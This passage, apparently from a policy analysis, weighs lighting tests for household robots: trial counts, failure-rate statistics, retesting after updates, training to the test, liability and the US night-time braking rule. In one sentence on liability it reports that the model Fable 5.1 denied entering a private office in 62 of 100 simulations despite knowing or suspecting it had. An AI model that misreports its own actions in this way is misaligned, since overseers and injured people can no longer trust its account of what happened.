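| 80% | 21% | 33% |
| 90% | 68% | 44% |
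| 95% | 92% | 14% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.2% |

Even a robot that fails one task in five would pass the test about 20% of the time. If its manufacturer tested it five times, it would have a 68% chance of passing at least once, so a rule has to count every attempt. With 200 trials and a pass mark of 180, two laboratories would disagree less than 1% of the time about a robot that succeeds in 95% of tasks. At Cowling's pace, 200 trials would take four hours for each kind of light. Laboratories would still disagree about a robot whose success rate is right at the pass mark, however many trials they ran.

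Light can differ in ways a lux meter doesn't detect, as the warmer colours in Cowling's normal condition showed. ISO also warned in 2020 that suitable test facilities were scarce. Several laboratories should therefore run a test on the same robots and publish how often they disagree before it becomes compulsory. They would probably agree sooner on whether a robot detects a standard dummy than on how well it tidies a kitchen, because the dummy test has fewer things to reset.

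### Would a pass predict safer use?

Rare failures are hard to rule out by counting. If a device misses a person with probability $p$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, a tester needs enough failure-free trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

The last row of the table uses the stereo camera specification's limit of $2.9\times10^{-7}$. The times assume Cowling's pace of 72 seconds per trial.

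| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials | Time without a break |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 35 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 6 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2.5 days |
| 0.000029% | about 10.3 million | about 24 years |

A single miss would raise the last figure from 10.3 million trials to about 16 million. An automatic rig that ran one trial per second could finish 10.3 million in four months, but the trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Ten million images of the same dummy under the same lamp would provide little evidence of how well a robot detects a child beside a sunny window.

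The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024) avoids this count by assuming that measurement errors are normally distributed and adding a margin of five standard deviations. The assumption is reasonable for small errors in matching two images, but hard to justify for a learned policy.

First, a policy's output has no single error to measure, because it is a series of movements and several different series may be safe. A 3 cm error that is harmless over a bare table is dangerous beside a hand, so no fixed distance separates safe movements from unsafe ones.

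A learned policy's errors can also be far from the right answer. In side light, the KTH team's robot often skipped the pear and moved straight to the plate, rather than missing the pear by slightly more. Widening a safety margin by a few centimetres doesn't correct an error like mistaking a child for a cushion.

Finally, rare large errors can be almost invisible in a normal-sized test. Suppose 99.9% of measurements have normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, while the remaining 0.1% come from a distribution ten times as wide. The probability of an outward error above $5\sigma$ is then about

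$$0.001\times P(Z>0.5)\approx3.1\times10^{-4}$$

where $Z$ follows a standard normal distribution. That is about a thousand times the limit in the specification. Yet a test with 1,000 measurements would have a 37% chance of containing none of the wide errors at all.

Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* takes a stronger position, arguing that no factory test can predict what a model trained on internet data will decide to do. This is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety. But a failed test can still reveal a danger, such as a robot driving into a dummy in a room lit at 30 lx, even if the manufacturer can't predict everything else the robot might do.

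A lighting test can reveal serious weaknesses and show that failures are uncommon under the tested conditions, but it can't establish that a learned policy has a failure rate as low as a few in ten million. It is still unknown whether robots that pass cause fewer injuries, because nobody has compared test results with accidents in homes.

### Software updates and training to the test

A robot may run a different policy a month after it leaves the laboratory. The European Union treats a change after sale as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it affects safety in certain ways. A planned policy update would usually fall outside this definition. The manufacturer still has to keep its declaration of conformity up to date, but the definition doesn't determine which updates need new lighting trials.

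A standard could require the manufacturer to run each updated policy on saved images from earlier tests and compare the movements it chooses with those of the previous policy. If the update changed the network, the camera processing or the person-detecting software, the manufacturer would also have to run real trials. These should include normal light as well as dim light, because *RoHIL* found that further training can make a policy worse in its original light.

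A full retest with 200 trials in each of four kinds of light takes 16 hours, or 192 hours a year for a robot updated monthly. Keeping the person-detecting software separate from the policy would reduce retesting, because policy updates would leave the detector unchanged. The stereo camera specification already requires a key, password or tool before anyone can alter what the device detects.

Publishing the exact test lights would also let manufacturers train for them. The KTH team improved some of its results by relighting recordings to match its test lights. That was fair in an experiment, but a manufacturer could use the same method to pass a test without making the robot better under any other light. The stereo camera specification has the manufacturer supply the test objects, which would make it easy to train a learned detector on them.

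Laboratories could publish a range of lamp positions, colours and strengths and draw the exact settings for each test at random. But if each laboratory drew its own settings, two might reach different results for the same robot because one drew harder lighting. A central body could avoid this by giving every laboratory the same secret settings, and could replace them each year. Laboratories should also supply their own dummies and household objects.

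### Do the benefits exceed the costs?

Europe has little accident data to help decide whether household robots need lighting tests. At an April 2026 meeting, the European Commission told experts that a study of machinery accidents relied mainly on workplace data. The study's contractor had tried to add non-work injuries from the European Injury Database, but the data structures were incompatible. Injuries from household robots, such as a scald in a kitchen, could therefore be missing from the figures regulators use.

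A break-even calculation shows how many injuries a lighting test would have to prevent to justify its cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that testing and retesting one model costs €200,000 a year and an average injury costs society €20,000. The test would then have to prevent ten injuries a year. If 20,000 of these robots are in use, that is one injury a year for every 2,000 robots, which seems a lot. If a million are in use, it is one for every 100,000. This comparison suggests that a requirement becomes easier to justify as sales grow, and that an expensive test would burden small manufacturers most.

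Liability law is the main alternative to requiring lighting tests in product standards. According to Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026), new EU rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treat software as a product. Courts will presume that a robot is defective if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use or breached mandatory safety requirements. They can also presume a defect where proving one would be excessively difficult. This gives manufacturers a reason to test in dim rooms even if no standard sets the light levels, and liability also covers dangers that the people writing a standard didn't foresee.

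However, liability compensates people only after they have been hurt. An injured person may also not know that the light was a cause, especially if the robot kept no record of its camera settings. The robot's own account may be unreliable. In one of Bhamidipaty and colleagues' scenarios, the model Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had. A test standard and a duty to keep logs would make liability work better.

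Another option is to require hardware that prevents the problem, such as a lamp or an infrared depth sensor. This could prevent more harm than testing robots that lack such hardware. But a rule that names a particular sensor may soon be out of date, and depth sensors have trouble with sunlight and glass. A test of the robot's performance lets manufacturers use a lamp, a sensor or better training data, whichever works.

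A broad requirement for lighting tests has not yet been shown to be beneficial. There is a stronger case for a short test of how well the robot detects people under different lighting, because it costs less and addresses the most serious failures.

### Night-time braking tests for cars

US car regulators have already written a lighting condition into a mandatory safety test. In 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which requires automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks. In part of the test, the car must avoid touching a pedestrian dummy, both in daylight and in darkness of at most 0.2 lx, where it has to rely on its headlights.

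As issued, the rule gives most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. No car has had to pass yet, so there is no evidence of how many lives the requirement saves. In January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule.

Crash data from earlier cars show that testing only in daylight can miss a weakness in the dark. In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, reported that cars with pedestrian braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than similar cars without it, but found no benefit on dark roads without street lights.

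The rule followed a voluntary commitment in 2016, when 20 carmakers promised to make automatic braking standard. That commitment covered crashes with other vehicles but not with pedestrians at night. A voluntary robot standard could leave a similar gap if it tested only obstacle avoidance in a bright room.

The precedent is useful mainly because it covers one safety function rather than everything the car's software does. Testers know what the car should do when a person is in its path and can measure whether it does. A regulator could similarly test whether a household robot stops for a dummy on a dark carpet.

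The car braking test is a weaker precedent for testing a whole policy. Oxford Martin School points out that self-driving cars operate in a structured and heavily mapped world with fixed traffic laws, whereas a kitchen has no equivalent. Stopping is the right response in the braking test, but a robot holding a tilted kettle has to bring it upright before stopping. The car test also covers only some situations. For example, its scenario with a child running out from behind parked cars takes place only in daylight.

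### Four forms of rule

A lighting rule doesn't have to set a pass mark for everything a robot does. Four forms place different demands on manufacturers:

| Form of rule | What the manufacturer must do | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test method without a threshold | Publish results from a fixed test | Buyers can compare robots | A poor robot can stay on sale |
| Declared light range | State where the robot works and prove it | Suits different kinds of robot | Lux alone doesn't describe shadows |
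| Pass or fail for detecting people | Never fail to danger under set lights | Targets serious injuries | Misses knives and hot liquids |
| Pass or fail for the whole policy | Meet limits on failure and harm in household tasks | Covers the most dangers | Nobody has agreed on tasks or limits |

A test method without a pass threshold is the easiest to introduce. IEC 62849 already includes a lighting test, apparently for driving, and European countries must adopt the standard nationally by the end of January 2027. A standards committee could add a test of grasping a few household objects under normal, dim and side light. A law could then require manufacturers to print the results on the box, as they do with energy labels. Since no robot would fail, an error in the test would do limited damage, and the published results would help a committee choose a threshold later.

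Requiring manufacturers to declare the lighting range in which a robot works would go further, because they would have to support that claim. A manufacturer might declare that its robot works from 20 to 2,000 lx, slows down outside that range, and asks for more light when it is too dark. The robot can estimate the light level from its camera's shutter time, gain and image brightness, or measure it with a light sensor. Laboratories would test the robot at both ends of the range and just outside it.

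Without a minimum range, a manufacturer could declare a narrow one, such as 400 to 600 lx, and pass easily. For general household use, a standard could require the range to include 30 lx, the level in a typical living room in the evening. It would also need a test with light from the side at constant illuminance, because a robot can work at both ends of its lux range and still fail when a shadow moves.

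The strongest case for a mandatory test is for a pass-or-fail test of whether the robot detects people. Failing to detect someone is clearly dangerous, and the stereo camera specification and the US braking rule provide a starting point. The robot should be allowed to stop in total darkness or direct sun, but not to keep driving towards someone it can't see. The committee would have to add what the stereo camera specification leaves out, especially moving cameras and distinguishing a child from furniture. The test should include a dummy lying on the floor in clothes that match the carpet.

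A lighting test can support only modest claims about failure rates. A manufacturer could show a miss rate below 1% for one set of conditions by running 299 trials without a miss. It could then reduce the remaining risk with independent sensors and limits on speed and force. During the trials, the robot should be moving and running the policy it will be sold with.

A pass-or-fail test for the whole policy would also cover tasks involving knives and hot soup, but the evidence doesn't yet support one. A committee would have to choose which tasks represent housework, decide how many failures to accept, and repeat the test after every major update. It would also have to score harm separately from success. If the test measured only success, a robot that finished most of its tasks but occasionally handed a toddler a knife could pass, while one that stayed still in dim light would fail.
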